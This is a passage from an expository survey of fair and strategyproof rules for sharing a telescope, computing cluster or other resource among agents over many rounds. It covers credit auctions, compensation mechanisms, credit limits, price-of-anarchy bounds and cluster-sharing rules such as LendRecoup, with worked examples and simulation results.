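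Lin and colleagues' 2026 paper on scheduling improves on this by keeping the uniform draw but replacing prices with a record of how much each agent's requests have harmed each of the others. With n equal agents, this rule secures the full 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of ideal utility in the limit of many rounds.

### Why turn-taking has no simple equilibrium

An agent may gain by asking for more if everybody else is playing safe. Under turn-taking, this incentive can rule out any equilibrium in static strategies. Onyeze, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Allocating Public Goods via Dynamic Max-Min Fairness*, prove that this can happen even with two identical agents and only two possible values. They first work out how often agents win in the long run if each requests the item at a fixed rate. Two agents with equal shares win equally often, unless one requests the item so rarely that she would win less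 often than the other even if she won every request.

Suppose agents A and B each value the item at 1 in 40% of rounds and at 0.4 in the other 60%. Each can choose what fraction of her best rounds to request.

- If both request the item only when it is worth 1, at least one of them asks in 64% of rounds. Each wins half of these, for a utility of 0.32 per round.
- A can do better by requesting it in every round. B still wins whenever she asks, because she has fewer wins, but A gets the remaining 60% of rounds. Her average value is 0.64, so she gets 0.384.
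- B's best reply is to request the item in half of all rounds, by adding some of her low-value ones. She wins all of them and gets 0.44.
- A now faces more competition and should go back to requesting the item only when it is worth 1. This gives her 0.35, compared with 0.32 if she kept asking every time.
- B's best reply to that is to request the item in every round, and the cycle starts again with the roles reversed.

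No pair of fixed request rates is stable in this example. An equilibrium does exist if agents may choose a rate at random before the first round and then keep it. Onyeze and colleagues do not find this a convincing model of behaviour, because an agent would have to keep her rate even if it turned out badly.

They propose a partial repair, called Win-Rate Matching, for agents with equal shares and the same value distribution. Each agent adjusts her request rate to match how often the group has received the item so far, with a small correction towards the rate that is best for the group. This correction fades over time. If one agent starts requesting more often, the others do too, and she loses her advantage. When everyone follows this strategy, each agent gets at least about 1 − 1/e of her ideal utility. For uniform values, the group's total falls short of the best possible by a fraction of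 order log n / n, compared with 1/√n for the guarantee against hostile opponents. However, the proof shows only that no agent gains by switching to a fixed request rate. An agent might still gain from a strategy that reacts to what the others do.

### Making the safe strategy an equilibrium

With capped requests, the safe strategy is an equilibrium up to a vanishing error. If the others request the item only in rounds when they want it, our agent cannot change their behaviour. Her chance of winning is the same for every request, and she has a fixed number of requests, so she should use them in the rounds she values most. This argument works for any drawing probabilities, so the organisers can choose them for safety and equal treatment without affecting anyone's incentives.

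Competitive subsidies at the 8/3 price do not have this property. In a large group where everyone requests the item only in her wanted rounds, a request costs (8/3)/e ≈ 0.98 credits on average. An agent who makes αT requests therefore ends up with about 2% of her credits unspent. If she has any use for the item outside her wanted rounds, she should request it more often. (Lin and colleagues state that the average cost is below one credit for groups of three or more, but their formula gives this only for groups of at least 12. In smaller groups, agents run out of credits slightly early instead.)

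The repair starts with the price. For n equal agents, Lin and colleagues replace 8/3 with

b = (n + 1) / (1 + n(1 − 1/n)^(n + 1)),

which makes the average cost of a request exactly one credit. This is 2.66 for ten agents and approaches e ≈ 2.72 in large groups. An agent who requests the item more often now runs out of credits before the end. She also makes requests cheaper for the others. With k requesters, each wins with probability 1/k and then pays b·k/(k + 1), so a request costs b/(k + 1) on average, and this falls as k rises. All she achieves is to win some less valuable rounds early on and to miss better ones at the end.

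An agent can still gain by requesting the item less often than the strategy prescribes. Suppose she can use it only half as often as her share allows. Under the strategy, she then requests it in some rounds when it is worthless to her. If she skips those rounds, the others pay more per request and may run out of credits before the end, leaving her less competition in the rounds she cares about.

To prevent this, the rule also sets a minimum number of requests. By round t, each agent must have requested the item at least t/n times, less an allowance of √(T log T). If she falls behind, the rule makes requests for her, so the item sometimes goes to an agent who has no use for it. The minimum is also very low when there are few rounds. For ten labs and 1,000 nights, the allowance is 83, so a lab needs only 17 requests by the end. Over 100,000 nights, it needs about 8,900 of its expected 10,000.

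With both changes, it is an approximate equilibrium for every agent to request the item in the rounds when she wants it. Each agent then gets 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of her ideal utility, which is always at least 1 − 1/e. The higher price in large groups slightly lowers the guarantee against hostile opponents, from 0.625 to 5/(3e) ≈ 0.61, because an agent's credits buy fewer wins.

Unequal shares need one more step, because a uniform draw favours large agents too much. If two agents with shares of 0.1 and 0.9 request the item exactly as often as their shares allow, and their credits last, the small one wins only 55% of her requests. Lin and colleagues therefore treat each agent as a team of small agents with equal shares, so an agent with a share of 0.9 gets nine members and one with a share of 0.1 gets one. The large agent can only say whether she wants her team to take part. The rule then randomly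 picks which members make a request, so she cannot coordinate them.

Both agents can then secure 61% of their ideal utility and get at least 65% of it in equilibrium. Capped requests do better in this two-agent example, yielding 91% both in equilibrium and against a hostile opponent. With many small agents, the cap guarantees only about half of ideal utility, and competitive subsidies are safer and much easier to run.

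## Guarantees built from reports and compensation between agents

Organisers can also ask an agent what the item is worth to her, if she has a reason not to exaggerate. The Guaranteed Utility Mechanism gives her one by requiring her to compensate each agent her report makes worse off, and requiring each agent it makes better off to pay her.

In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, Csóka, Liu and colleagues show that when agents can pay each other in money, a truthful agent secures a fixed expected utility. These secured utilities add up to the highest total utility the group could expect. They can be added because money gives the agents a common unit. A version with virtual payments works without money but secures less.

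### Settling the reports one at a time

In an example from *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (Csóka, 2026), three agents decide whether to carry out a joint project. Each privately learns whether the project is worth 10 or −6 to her, with equal probability. The total value is positive if at least two agents value it at 10, so the organisers go ahead if at least two report 10. If everyone is honest, the expected total utility is 9, or 3 for each agent.

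The mechanism processes the reports in a fixed order. After each one, it recalculates what every agent can expect from the project, treating the remaining reports as random. Suppose the reports are −6, −6 and 10.

- Before any report, each agent expects 3.
- Agent 1 reports −6. The project now needs a 10 from both of the others, who each expect 2.5. Agent 1 pays each of them 0.5.
- Agent 2 reports −6, which stops the project. Agent 3's expectation falls from 2.5 to 0, so agent 2 pays her 2.5. Agent 1's expectation rises from −1.5 to 0, because there is no longer a one-in-four chance of a project that would cost her 6. She pays agent 2 1.5.
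- Agent 3 reports 10. This changes nothing for the others, so nobody pays.

Agent 3 gets no project but receives 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, exactly what she expected at the start.

The same accounting applies to any honest agent. Her total at any point is what she can still expect from the decision plus the payments she has received so far. If another agent's report changes what she can expect, an equal and opposite payment cancels the change, so her total stays the same. Her own report can change the total, but these changes average to zero over her possible values, because everyone's earlier expectations were already averages over those values. Her expected utility therefore stays at its starting level, whatever the others report.

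This argument holds only if the organisers have her distribution right and the others know nothing about her current value when they report. Csóka notes that the exact construction is not robust to even small departures from this independence.

The guarantee is also only an average. If the other two agents both report 10, agent 3 ends up with 11 when her value is 10 and with −5 when it is −6. Averaging the payments over all possible processing orders keeps the guarantee and treats the agents alike. Csóka and Viczián (2026), in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, prove that this averaged version also minimises the sum of the variances of the agents' utilities, among all balanced payment rules that provide the guarantee for the same decisions. (With public random events, it needs a small adjustment.)

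### Why coalitions cannot gain

*Guaranteed Payoff Equilibrium* introduces a name for outcomes of this kind. A guaranteed utility equilibrium is a set of strategies with two properties:

- each agent i's strategy secures her a utility C_i, whatever the others do;
- the levels C_i add up to the highest total utility the group can achieve.

Suppose some agents form a coalition while the outsiders keep to their strategies. The outsiders still get at least their secured levels, and the total for all agents cannot rise. The coalition therefore cannot get more than the sum of its members' secured levels, which it already had. Side payments within the coalition do not change this, because they add nothing to its total.

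All Nash equilibria must also give the same utilities. As in any game, no agent can get less in equilibrium than she can secure. Here the utilities that agents can secure add up to the highest achievable total, so no agent can get more either.

In a guaranteed utility equilibrium, honesty need not be an agent's best reply to every strategy the others might use. If the other two agents in the project example always report −6, the averaged payments give an agent 6 when she reports 10 and nothing when she reports −6, so she does better by always reporting 10 than by being honest, which gives her 3 on average. Safronov's *Efficient Coalition-Proof Full Implementation* shows that, except in special cases, no mechanism of this type can make honesty a dominant strategy for every coalition.

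Without money, there may be no common unit for adding utilities. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives a definition that doesn't require adding them. Under this definition, each agent can secure her payoff alone, and no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. A coalition then cannot help one of its members without hurting another, because outsiders can secure their payoffs whatever the coalition does.

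### What the expected-externality mechanism lacks

The classical way to make agents take account of each other is the expected-externality mechanism, or AGV. Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published it in 1979. It pays each agent for the expected effect of her report on the others. Honest reporting is an equilibrium and leads to efficient decisions, and the payments balance. But AGV calculates the effect of each report as if nobody else had reported yet, and it splits the cost of each agent's payment equally among the others.

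Csóka's project example shows what this does to an honest agent. The table gives her utility averaged over her own two possible values.

| Reports of the other two | AGV | Guaranteed Utility Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 1 | 3 |
| One 10, one −6 | 5 | 3 |
| Both −6 | 1 | 3 |

If the others are honest too, she averages 3 under both mechanisms. But under AGV, two hostile agents can hold her to 1 by always reporting −6. Each report on its own would lower her expectation by only 0.5, so each agent pays her 0.5. Together, the two reports stop the project and lower her expectation by 3.

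A coalition can profit from this gap. Suppose the project is worth −6 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, but both report 10. Under AGV, the joint utility of agents 1 and 2 rises from 1 to 6 if agent 3 reports −6, and from 3 to 4 if she reports 10. On average they gain 3 and agent 3 loses 4. The other 1 is lost because the project sometimes goes ahead when its total value is negative. Under the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism with averaged payments, agent 3 loses nothing on average and the coalition bears the whole loss of 1.

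Equal sharing causes a separate problem. In an example from *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Csóka, 2021), Blue makes a report that raises Red's expected utility by $15 and lowers Green's by $5. Blue should receive the net gain of $10. If Red and Green split this payment equally, Green pays $5 on top of the $5 it lost from the report. With direct compensation, Red pays $15 and Green receives $5.

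Agents who report repeatedly may be able to make money just by changing their reports. In another of Csóka's examples, Blue and Red keep updating the probability that they will strongly favour a project that harms Green. Under the dynamic version of AGV, an agent pays to raise her reported probability and earns money by lowering it, at a price proportional to the other's previous report. If both switch between 0 and 1 together, they raise their reports when the price is 0 and lower them when it is 2, and most of the money they gain comes from the remaining agents. Direct compensation with averaged payments makes the price the same for raising and lowering a report, so the scheme earns nothing.

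These problems are easy to miss because they need at least three agents. Csóka and Viczián note that AGV already provides the guarantee with two. For single decisions, Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* (2018) had also replaced aggregate payments with direct compensation between each pair of agents, and obtained the same guarantee.

### When the organisers do not know the distributions

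The mechanism so far assumes that the organisers know the agents' value distributions, which they rarely do. In Csóka's work on prior-free mechanisms, the agents first report their distributions. The organisers then run the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism as if these reports were true, and add constant payments that bring each agent up to her target.

Let C_i be the level that the mechanism secures for agent i under the reported distributions, and let f_i be her target. The levels C_i sum to the largest possible total for those distributions. If the target function is universally feasible, the targets f_i sum to no more than this. The organisers can therefore find constants τ_i that sum to zero and satisfy

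C_i + τ_i ≥ f_i for every agent i.

Agents who lie about their distributions only change the case for which the organisers set up the mechanism. An honest agent gets at least her target level in every such case, so the lies cannot push her below it. With money, each agent can therefore secure any universally feasible target, including the fair floor.

Csóka works this out for the three equal-share agents from the section on utility targets. Their values are uniform on [2, 14], uniform on [5, 11] and always 8, and their floors of 3⅔, 3⅙ and 2⅔ sum to 9½. Giving the item to whoever values it most yields 9 15/16 on average, leaving a surplus of 7/16.

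Before any payments, the agents can expect 4 15/16, 3 and 2 from this allocation. The next table shows how the mechanism settles three kinds of reports, leaving out the constants.

| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Winner | Net payments to agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | Anything up to 11 | Agent 1 | −5, +3, +2 |
| 8 or less | More than 8 | Agent 2 | +3.75, −5.75, +2 |
| 8 or less | 8 or less | Agent 3 | +3.75, +2.25, −6 |

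In the first row, agent 1's report leaves the others with no chance of winning, so she pays them the 3 and 2 they had expected. (If she reports a value between 8 and 11, the payments between her and agent 2 depend on the exact value.) Agent 3 ends up with 2 in every row, because her value is never uncertain.

The constants then take 61/48, or about 1.27, from agent 1. Of this amount, agent 2 needs 1/6 and agent 3 needs 2/3 to reach their floors, and the organisers can divide the remaining 7/16 as they like. Since the floors sum to less than the total, a coalition may now gain by lying about its distributions, but at most it gains the part of the surplus that honest outsiders would otherwise have received.

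In Csóka's setting, an agent can always secure at least its floor on average by reporting honestly, so it gets at least that much on average in any equilibrium. Csóka does not predict that agents will report honestly.

### Replacing money with credit limits

If the agents play T rounds and cannot pay each other, the organisers can record the payments without collecting them. They first need a common scale for the agents' utilities. In the three-agent example, Csóka again multiplies the first agent's values by 0.84 and the second's by 0.96. This scaling gives every agent more than her floor. Once everybody has reported their distributions, an agent who reported honestly can secure this higher level in the long run, whatever the other two do in the rounds. Before the reports, she can count only on her floor, because she doesn't know what the others will report.

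For each ordered pair of agents, the organisers keep a running balance of how much the first agent's reports have helped or harmed the second. If the net harm exceeds a credit limit, they exclude the first agent from all later rounds. An honest agent's reports help and harm equally on average, so her balance typically moves only about √T from zero. An agent who keeps exaggerating does steady harm and eventually exceeds the limit. The limits in the example are between 2.93 and 5.13 times √T · ln T.

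There are two sources of loss. The others can stop just short of their limits and leave an honest agent with compensation that she never receives. She may also reach one of her own limits through bad luck. Agent 1 therefore secures

3⅔ · T − 10.26 · √T · ln T − 13.25.

The formula guarantees her 39% of her total fair floor after 1,000 rounds, 74% after 10,000 and 90% after 100,000. In the repeated first-price auction, she could secure 73% by bidding one credit in every round, and the formula exceeds that only after about 8,700 rounds. Agent 3, whose value never changes, could secure her whole floor in that auction with the same bid, but under this method she may lose up to 5.86 · √T · ln T. Csóka conjectures that a better method could reduce the losses to order ln T.

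### The loss for small shares

For any number of agents and any shares, Csóka proves that an agent with share α secures her target minus

√T · ln(T/α) · R + R · exp(S² / (2α²)).

With independent rounds, R is the range of her possible values. S measures how strongly one of her reports can affect others, and here it equals 1. The second term does not depend on T, but it is enormous for small shares. If α = 0.1, it is R · exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹ R. With values uniform on [0, 1], the bound therefore guarantees nothing for the first 6 × 10²² rounds.

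This term comes from the chance that an honest agent reaches one of her limits. Csóka's proof makes each agent's limits proportional to her share, but her balance can vary just as much even if her share is small. With ten equal agents and a million rounds, the proof shows only that her chance of reaching her limit with any given other agent is at most 27%. Added up over all nine, the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't restrict her chance of reaching at least one limit.

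The result looks even worse because the last step uses a cruder approximation. Without that approximation, the same argument would give a nontrivial guarantee after about 1.5 trillion rounds, which is still useless in practice.

Higher limits help much more. Suppose ten equal agents have values uniform on [0, 1] and the limit for each pair is √(2T · ln(9T)), measured in the value units of the agent who would be harmed. By the same inequality, an honest agent reaches any given limit with probability at most 1/(9T), so her expected loss from bad luck over all T rounds is at most 1. The other nine can leave her short by up to 9 · √(2T · ln(9T)), so the guarantee starts at about 290,000 rounds. The huge constant therefore comes from the choice of limits, and virtual payments do not require it. The proved bound for the budget-following bid in the first-price auction is still far better, starting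 at about 7,500 rounds for the same agents.

### What the organisers have to know and calculate

An auctioneer only has to compare the bids and deduct the winner's payment. Csóka points out that the same rule works for every combination of distributions. Under the virtual-payment mechanism, the organisers must collect all the distributions and find suitable weights for that combination. In every round, they must then calculate how each report changes the prospects of each other agent. For ten agents, they would keep 90 balances.

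Honest agents only have to report their distributions once and their values in each round, whereas in the auction they have to calculate their own bids.

The two methods also distribute utility above the floors differently. In the virtual-payment mechanism, the organisers choose the weights, so they have to decide who benefits. In the auction, who benefits depends on the bids.

Virtual payments sometimes have a better proved guarantee than the auction. For agent 1 in the three-agent example, Csóka's logarithmic bound for the auction gives a loss of about 455 · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/T). This is larger than the loss from virtual payments until about 2,250 rounds and smaller afterwards.

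Compensation between agents also covers situations that the auction theorem does not. For example, an agent may take hidden actions that change her later needs, such as paying for a better forecast of them or making her schedule more flexible. The organisers then include the effect on later rounds when they calculate how a report changes the others' prospects.

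## What the guarantees cost in efficiency

An organisation that shares a telescope also cares how much good use the telescope gets overall. Measuring this means adding up the agents' utilities, but without money each agent's utility has its own unit. If a lab multiplied all its values by ten, it would bid as before and secure the same fraction of its ideal utility, but its utility would dominate the total. In their work on competitive subsidies, Lin and colleagues therefore call total welfare ill-defined in this setting.

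### When all agents are alike

Adding up the agents' values makes sense if all agents have equal shares and the same value distribution. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the values can then be compared even without knowing the distribution. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium.

If every agent can secure a fraction λ of her ideal utility, the price of anarchy is at most 1/λ. The proof starts from an allocation rule that maximizes total utility. Since the agents are interchangeable, assigning their roles in this rule at random leaves the total unchanged and gives each agent the item in at most 1/n of the rounds. Each agent's utility is then at most her ideal utility, so the maximum total is at most n times the ideal utility. In equilibrium every agent gets at least a fraction λ of her ideal utility, so together they get at least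 a fraction λ of the maximum total. The bound is 2 for the strategies that secure one half, 1.71 for the static random bid and 1.6 for competitive subsidies, which secure 0.625.

In their work on random bids, Lin and colleagues state this conversion assuming only equal shares, but it also requires the agents' values to have identical distributions. Suppose two agents have equal shares, and one always values the item at 10 while the other always values it at 1. Their ideal utilities are 5 and 0.5, which add up to 5.5, but giving every item to the first agent yields 10.

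These bounds can be pessimistic even among identical agents. In the large groups of on-off agents where no allocation delivers more than about 63% of everyone's ideal utility, delivering half of that ideal achieves 79% of the best possible total.

Fair floors do not have this gap. With equal shares and a common distribution, each agent's floor is 1/n of the best total, so the floors add up to that total. Csóka shows that every equilibrium of the first-price credit auction gives each agent at least her floor, up to a vanishing loss per round. Among identical agents, every equilibrium is therefore efficient in the limit of many rounds, and the price of anarchy tends to 1. No agent can get noticeably more than her floor, because nothing is left over. The total is just as high if every agent plays the securing strategy, whether or not this is an equilibrium.

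Convergence may be slow. For ten agents with values uniform on [0, 1], the proved bound guarantees 90% of the best total only after about 100,000 rounds.

The auction compares well here with rules that only let agents request the item. In the version of competitive subsidies that makes the safe strategy an equilibrium, the same ten agents request the item only for their top tenth of draws, so nobody requests it in about 35% of rounds. Total utility is 0.62 per round, while the auction's equilibria approach 0.91. The two rules guarantee almost the same fraction of ideal utility, but the auction also allocates the item in rounds when nobody values it highly.

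The difficulty returns when shares are unequal, even if the distributions are the same. Two agents with uniform values and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have floors of 0.474 and 0.091, which add up to 0.565. Giving each item to whoever values it more would yield a total of 0.667, but it would also give both agents the same utility, which the organisers chose unequal shares to avoid.

### Improvements that everyone shares

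For unequal agents, Csóka replaces the total with the Pareto price of anarchy. A list of utilities x has a Pareto price of anarchy of at most λ if no allocation gives every agent i more than λ·x_i. This measure does not depend on units, because multiplying one agent's values by ten multiplies both sides of that agent's comparison by ten.

As a rough bound, no allocation can give every agent e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.582 times her fair floor. The shares add up to 1, so in any allocation at least one agent gets the item in no more than her share of rounds. Her utility is then at most her ideal utility, which is less than e/(e − 1) times her floor.

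Csóka lowers this factor to 1.283 in his work on prior-free mechanisms. The floors are then at least 1/1.283, or 77.9%, of the way to any improvement that all agents share in equal proportion. Every equilibrium of the first-price credit auction gives each agent at least her floor in the limit, so the auction's Pareto price of anarchy is also at most 1.283.

Suppose fifty labs have shares of 0.01 each, and each can use the telescope one night in a hundred. A survey project has the remaining share of one half and can use any night. If every usable night is worth 1, the labs' floors add up to 0.317 per night and the project's floor is 0.5. The weighted-rank rule delivers exactly these floors and gives the labs half of all nights. There is room for improvement because many of those nights go to a lab that cannot use them, when the project could.

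At least one lab can use the telescope on 39.5% of nights. If the labs get nearly all of those nights (38.8% of the total) and the project gets the other 61.2%, each lab and the project are 22% above their floors, not far from the maximum of 28.3%.

Most groups have less room than this to give every agent more than its floor. In Csóka's earlier example with three agents, the floors add up to 9.5 and the best total is about 9.94, so no allocation can give all three agents more than 4.6% above their floors.

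The measure leaves out gains that only some agents could enjoy. Suppose that a lab and a survey project have equal shares, and the lab can use the telescope on 1% of nights. The lab's floor is 0.00995, almost all of the 0.01 it could possibly use, so no allocation can improve both floors by more than about 0.5%. The project's floor is 0.5, but it could have 0.99 without taking any night the lab can use. In a real auction, the lab would have little reason to spend credits on nights it cannot use, so the project would probably get much more than its floor, though the bound of 1.283 does not prove this.

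### The capacity argument

To prove the bound, Csóka supposes that some allocation gives every agent more than λ times her floor. He first reduces the values to on-off values, using the step functions from the comparison of the fair floor with ideal utility. If an agent's total utility exceeds λ times her floor, the same is true for at least one step function, which can replace her values. This replacement doesn't affect the other agents, because the allocation depends only on ranks.

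We can write the probability that agent i wants the item as 1 − e^(−α_i·τ_i). For a small share α_i, τ_i is roughly the ratio of how often she wants the item to how often her share entitles her to it. In these terms, her floor is α_i(1 − e^(−τ_i)).

A group of agents cannot use the item more often than at least one of them wants it. If everybody gets at least λ times her floor, each group must therefore satisfy

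λ · Σ α_i(1 − e^(−τ_i)) ≤ 1 − e^(−Σ α_i·τ_i),

where both sums run over the members of the group. Csóka calls this limit the group's capacity.

If all agents have the same τ, the inequality for the whole population gives λ ≤ 1, so no common improvement is possible. One is possible only when some agents want the item more often, relative to their shares, than others do. But an agent with a very low τ already gets nearly every item she wants. For λ = 1.283, the inequality for a single agent rules out any τ below y₀ ≈ 0.52.

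Next, sort the agents by τ, starting with the lowest, and apply the inequality to the first agent, the first two, and so on. This limits how much of the total share can belong to agents with low τ. The most favourable population meets all these limits exactly. It is a continuum of tiny agents with steadily rising τ, and the total share it can hold is

∫ (1/y² − 1/(y(e^y − 1))) dy, with y running from y₀ to infinity.

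The shares have to add up to 1. A higher λ raises y₀ and shrinks the integral, which equals 1 at λ ≈ 1.2828. At λ = 1.283 the integral is slightly below 1, so no population is possible.

### Why keeping to the shares gives a higher score

In the example with fifty labs, the improvement gave the survey project 61% of the nights, although its share is one half. Organisers may not want to allow this. Csóka shows that if nobody may take the item in more than her share of rounds on average, no allocation gives everybody more than 1.147 times her floor. Under this limit, the floors are 87.2% optimal.

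The proof also requires that λ(1 − e^(−τ_i)) not exceed 1, because an on-off agent who gets the item in at most a fraction α_i of rounds has a utility of at most α_i. For λ = 1.147, this rules out agents with τ above 2.05, who want the item so often that their floors are already close to their shares. The capacity limit for a single agent rules out τ below about 0.28. The remaining agents are too similar for a common improvement of more than 14.7%.

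The figure of 87.2% is higher than 77.9% only because the floors are compared with fewer allocations; the agents get nothing extra. In the example, the limit on shares holds the survey project to its floor of 0.5. No allocation within the limit can then make everyone better off, so the floors count as fully optimal even though the labs still end up with nights they cannot use.

### Computing clusters and other divisible pools

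Many agents can use a computing cluster at once, and their needs change from hour to hour. *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) studies a pool to which each agent contributes a fixed number of units per round. An agent could keep her units instead, so her fixed portion is the natural benchmark. Units up to her current demand are all worth the same to her, and units beyond it are worth less or nothing.

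Three properties matter in such a pool:

- *Sharing incentive.* An honest agent never does worse in the pool than with her own fixed portion.
- *Strategyproofness.* No agent can gain by misreporting her demand, whatever the others report.
- *Pareto efficiency.* No other allocation makes one agent better off without making another worse off. In this model, nobody may receive units beyond her demand while somebody else still needs them.

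If units beyond an agent's demand are worthless to her, static max-min fairness has all three properties. In each round, it makes the smallest allocation, relative to the agent's contribution, as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It gives nobody more than she asks for while others need more. An agent with unmet demand is already at the highest level the rule allows, so asking for more does not help. Allocations also don't depend on earlier rounds, so she cannot gain by holding back now to get more later. Since she could always get her own portion by asking for exactly that amount, honesty never leaves her worse off than she would be with that portion.

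Dynamic max-min fairness, the counterpart of the turn-taking rule for divisible resources, gives priority to the agents who have received the least so far. It is Pareto efficient but lacks both other properties. Freeman and colleagues give an example with three agents who each contribute 3 units per round. In each of the first nine rounds, they need and receive 1, 2 and 6 units. In the tenth round they need 9, 9 and 6. The first agent has received the least, so the rule gives her all 9 units. The second agent ends up with 18 units in total, but she would have had 21 on her own.

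Under this rule, an agent can also gain by asking for less than she needs. Suppose three agents each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. The first needs 3 units in every round, the second needs 3 in rounds 1 and 3, and the third needs 3 in round 2. If the first agent reports her needs honestly, she gets 3.375 units in total. If she asks for nothing in the first round, she has priority later and gets 3.75.

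However, Freeman and colleagues prove two impossibility results that apply when extra units have even a small value. They give the example of spare processors, which can run second copies of tasks in case the first ones fail.

No Pareto-efficient rule can guarantee agents any positive fraction of the value they would get from their fixed portions. Suppose two agents contribute one unit each, and one needs two units while the other needs none. An efficient rule must give both units to the first agent, leaving the second with nothing, even though her own unit would have some value to her.

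A Pareto-efficient rule also cannot be strategyproof. Suppose neither of the two agents needs anything. The rule must still allocate both units, so at least one agent gets fewer than two. She can get both by falsely claiming to need two, because efficiency then requires the rule to give them to her.

The remaining pair is easy to combine. Fixed portions satisfy strategyproofness and the sharing incentive, but they waste whatever an agent does not need.

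Freeman and colleagues' flexible lending mechanism lies in between. Each agent starts with as many tokens as the units she will contribute over the whole process. She spends one token on each unit she receives and must leave when she runs out. The mechanism is strategyproof and gives her at least half as many of the units she needs as her fixed portion would have. In their simulations, agents got at least 98% of what fixed portions would have given them, and on average 15 times as much.

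The proved fraction of one half cannot be improved, because an agent may have to spend tokens on units she does not need. Suppose 101 agents contribute one unit each per round for 100 rounds. Agent 1 needs one unit in the first round and one in the last. Agent 2 needs 100 units in every round, and nobody else needs anything. In the first round, agent 2 gets 100 units and uses up all her tokens. The other 100 agents must then take 101 units per round, which is 1.01 each. By the last round, agent 1 has 0.02 tokens left, so she receives 1.02 useful units in total instead of 2.

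### Paying back what an agent has lent

Static max-min fairness has a different problem because it ignores past rounds. In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) describe three agents who each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Two of them need 2 units in every round, while the third needs nothing until the last round, when she needs 6. All three need 6 units in total, but the first two get 4 each and the third gets 1, with nothing in return for the units she lent in the first two rounds.

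Vuppalapati and colleagues proposed a rule called Karma in 2023 to correct this. It guarantees each agent a set fraction of her portion whenever she needs it. The other units, including those that agents give up, go first to agents who have received the least so far. An agent earns credits when others borrow units she has given up, and loses credits when she borrows. If the guaranteed fraction is zero, Karma is the same as dynamic max-min fairness and can leave agents worse off than their fixed portions would. Guaranteeing the full portion restores the sharing incentive but does not make the rule strategyproof.

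Zahedi and Freeman set a stronger requirement, which they call credit fairness. Each agent's credit balance starts at zero and may become negative. She gains a credit for each unit she lends that others use, and the total number of credits can never grow. In each round, her entitlement is her own portion plus her balance. No agent may receive more than her entitlement while another agent who still needs more receives less than her own entitlement. An agent can therefore receive less than her own portion only to repay what she borrowed.

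For Pareto-efficient rules, credit fairness implies the sharing incentive. Their rule LendRecoup has all three properties and works as follows:

1. If there are enough units, everybody gets what she needs, and the leftover units go to agents with low demand.
2. If there are too few, the rule first meets each agent's demand up to her entitlement.
3. Any units that remain go to agents with unmet demand, starting with those who have received the least relative to their contributions.
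4. Each agent's balance then rises by her portion and falls by the number of units she received.

In the example, the third agent enters the last round with 2 credits. She is entitled to 3 units and gets all of them. Each agent ends up with 3 units.

Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no rule that treats agents alike can be strategyproof, Pareto efficient and credit fair. Their proof uses five rounds and three agents with one unit each. The first agent needs one unit in round 1, two in round 2 and three in round 5. If she reports her needs honestly, she gets 4 units in total. If she pretends to need nothing in round 1, she lends a unit she could have used, but the claim she gains gets her half a unit more in round 2 and one unit more in round 5, for a total of 4.5.

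Under LendRecoup, an agent cannot gain within a single round by misreporting, so misreporting can benefit her only if she plans for later rounds. The table shows which properties each rule has when units beyond an agent's demand are worthless to that agent.

| Rule | Pareto efficient | Strategyproof | Sharing incentive | Credit fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed portions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
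| Static max-min | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dynamic max-min | Yes | No | No | No |
| Karma, part of the portion guaranteed | Yes | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| LendRecoup | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### How often sharing hurts in practice

Zahedi and Freeman compared four of these rules in simulations with 50 agents and 500 rounds, repeated 50 times. They took the agents' demands from roughly a month of 2011 records from a Google cluster with about 12,500 machines. Each round lasted 15 minutes, and an agent's demand was the processing power requested by the tasks submitted in that time. Each agent's fixed portion was her average demand, and Karma guaranteed half of that portion.

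| Average over 50 repetitions | LendRecoup | Static max-min | Dynamic max-min | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents worse off than with a fixed portion | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Lowest utility, relative to a fixed portion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Worst-off agent compared with the median, by utility per unit contributed | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Worst-off agent compared with the median, by gain over a fixed portion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

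All four rules are Pareto efficient, so total utility was the same under each, and they differed only in who benefited. Under dynamic max-min fairness and Karma, about 36% of agents would have done better on their own, though the worst-off agent lost only about 4% on average. That loss may be too small to make anyone leave the pool, but an agent who can measure it has a reason to complain.

LendRecoup avoided these losses but scored lower on equality of utility per unit contributed, at 0.26 compared with 0.42 for dynamic max-min fairness. This is probably because it repays loans first and uses only what is left to even out the agents' totals. LendRecoup scored slightly higher on the other measure of equality, which compares how much agents gained from sharing. Zahedi and Freeman do not explain why the two measures rank the mechanisms differently.

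All agents in the simulations report truthfully, although three of the four rules can reward misreporting. Each agent's portion also equals her average demand, so nobody is a lender or a borrower in the long run. Results could differ in a pool where some agents always need more than they contribute.

### The price of strategyproofness with several resources

Jobs on a cluster usually need processors and memory together. If an agent needs them in fixed proportions, one can measure her utility by the fraction she gets of the resource she needs most. This gives all agents a common unit, so their total utility is well-defined again.

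Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, ask how much of this total a strategyproof rule must give up. They define the fair-ratio as the highest total achievable by a fair allocation divided by the rule's total, in the worst case. A fair allocation here is one that satisfies the sharing incentive and in which no agent prefers another's bundle to her own. Comparing rules with the unrestricted optimum instead would hide the differences between them, because any rule that satisfies the sharing incentive can fall short of that optimum by a factor of m, the number of resources.

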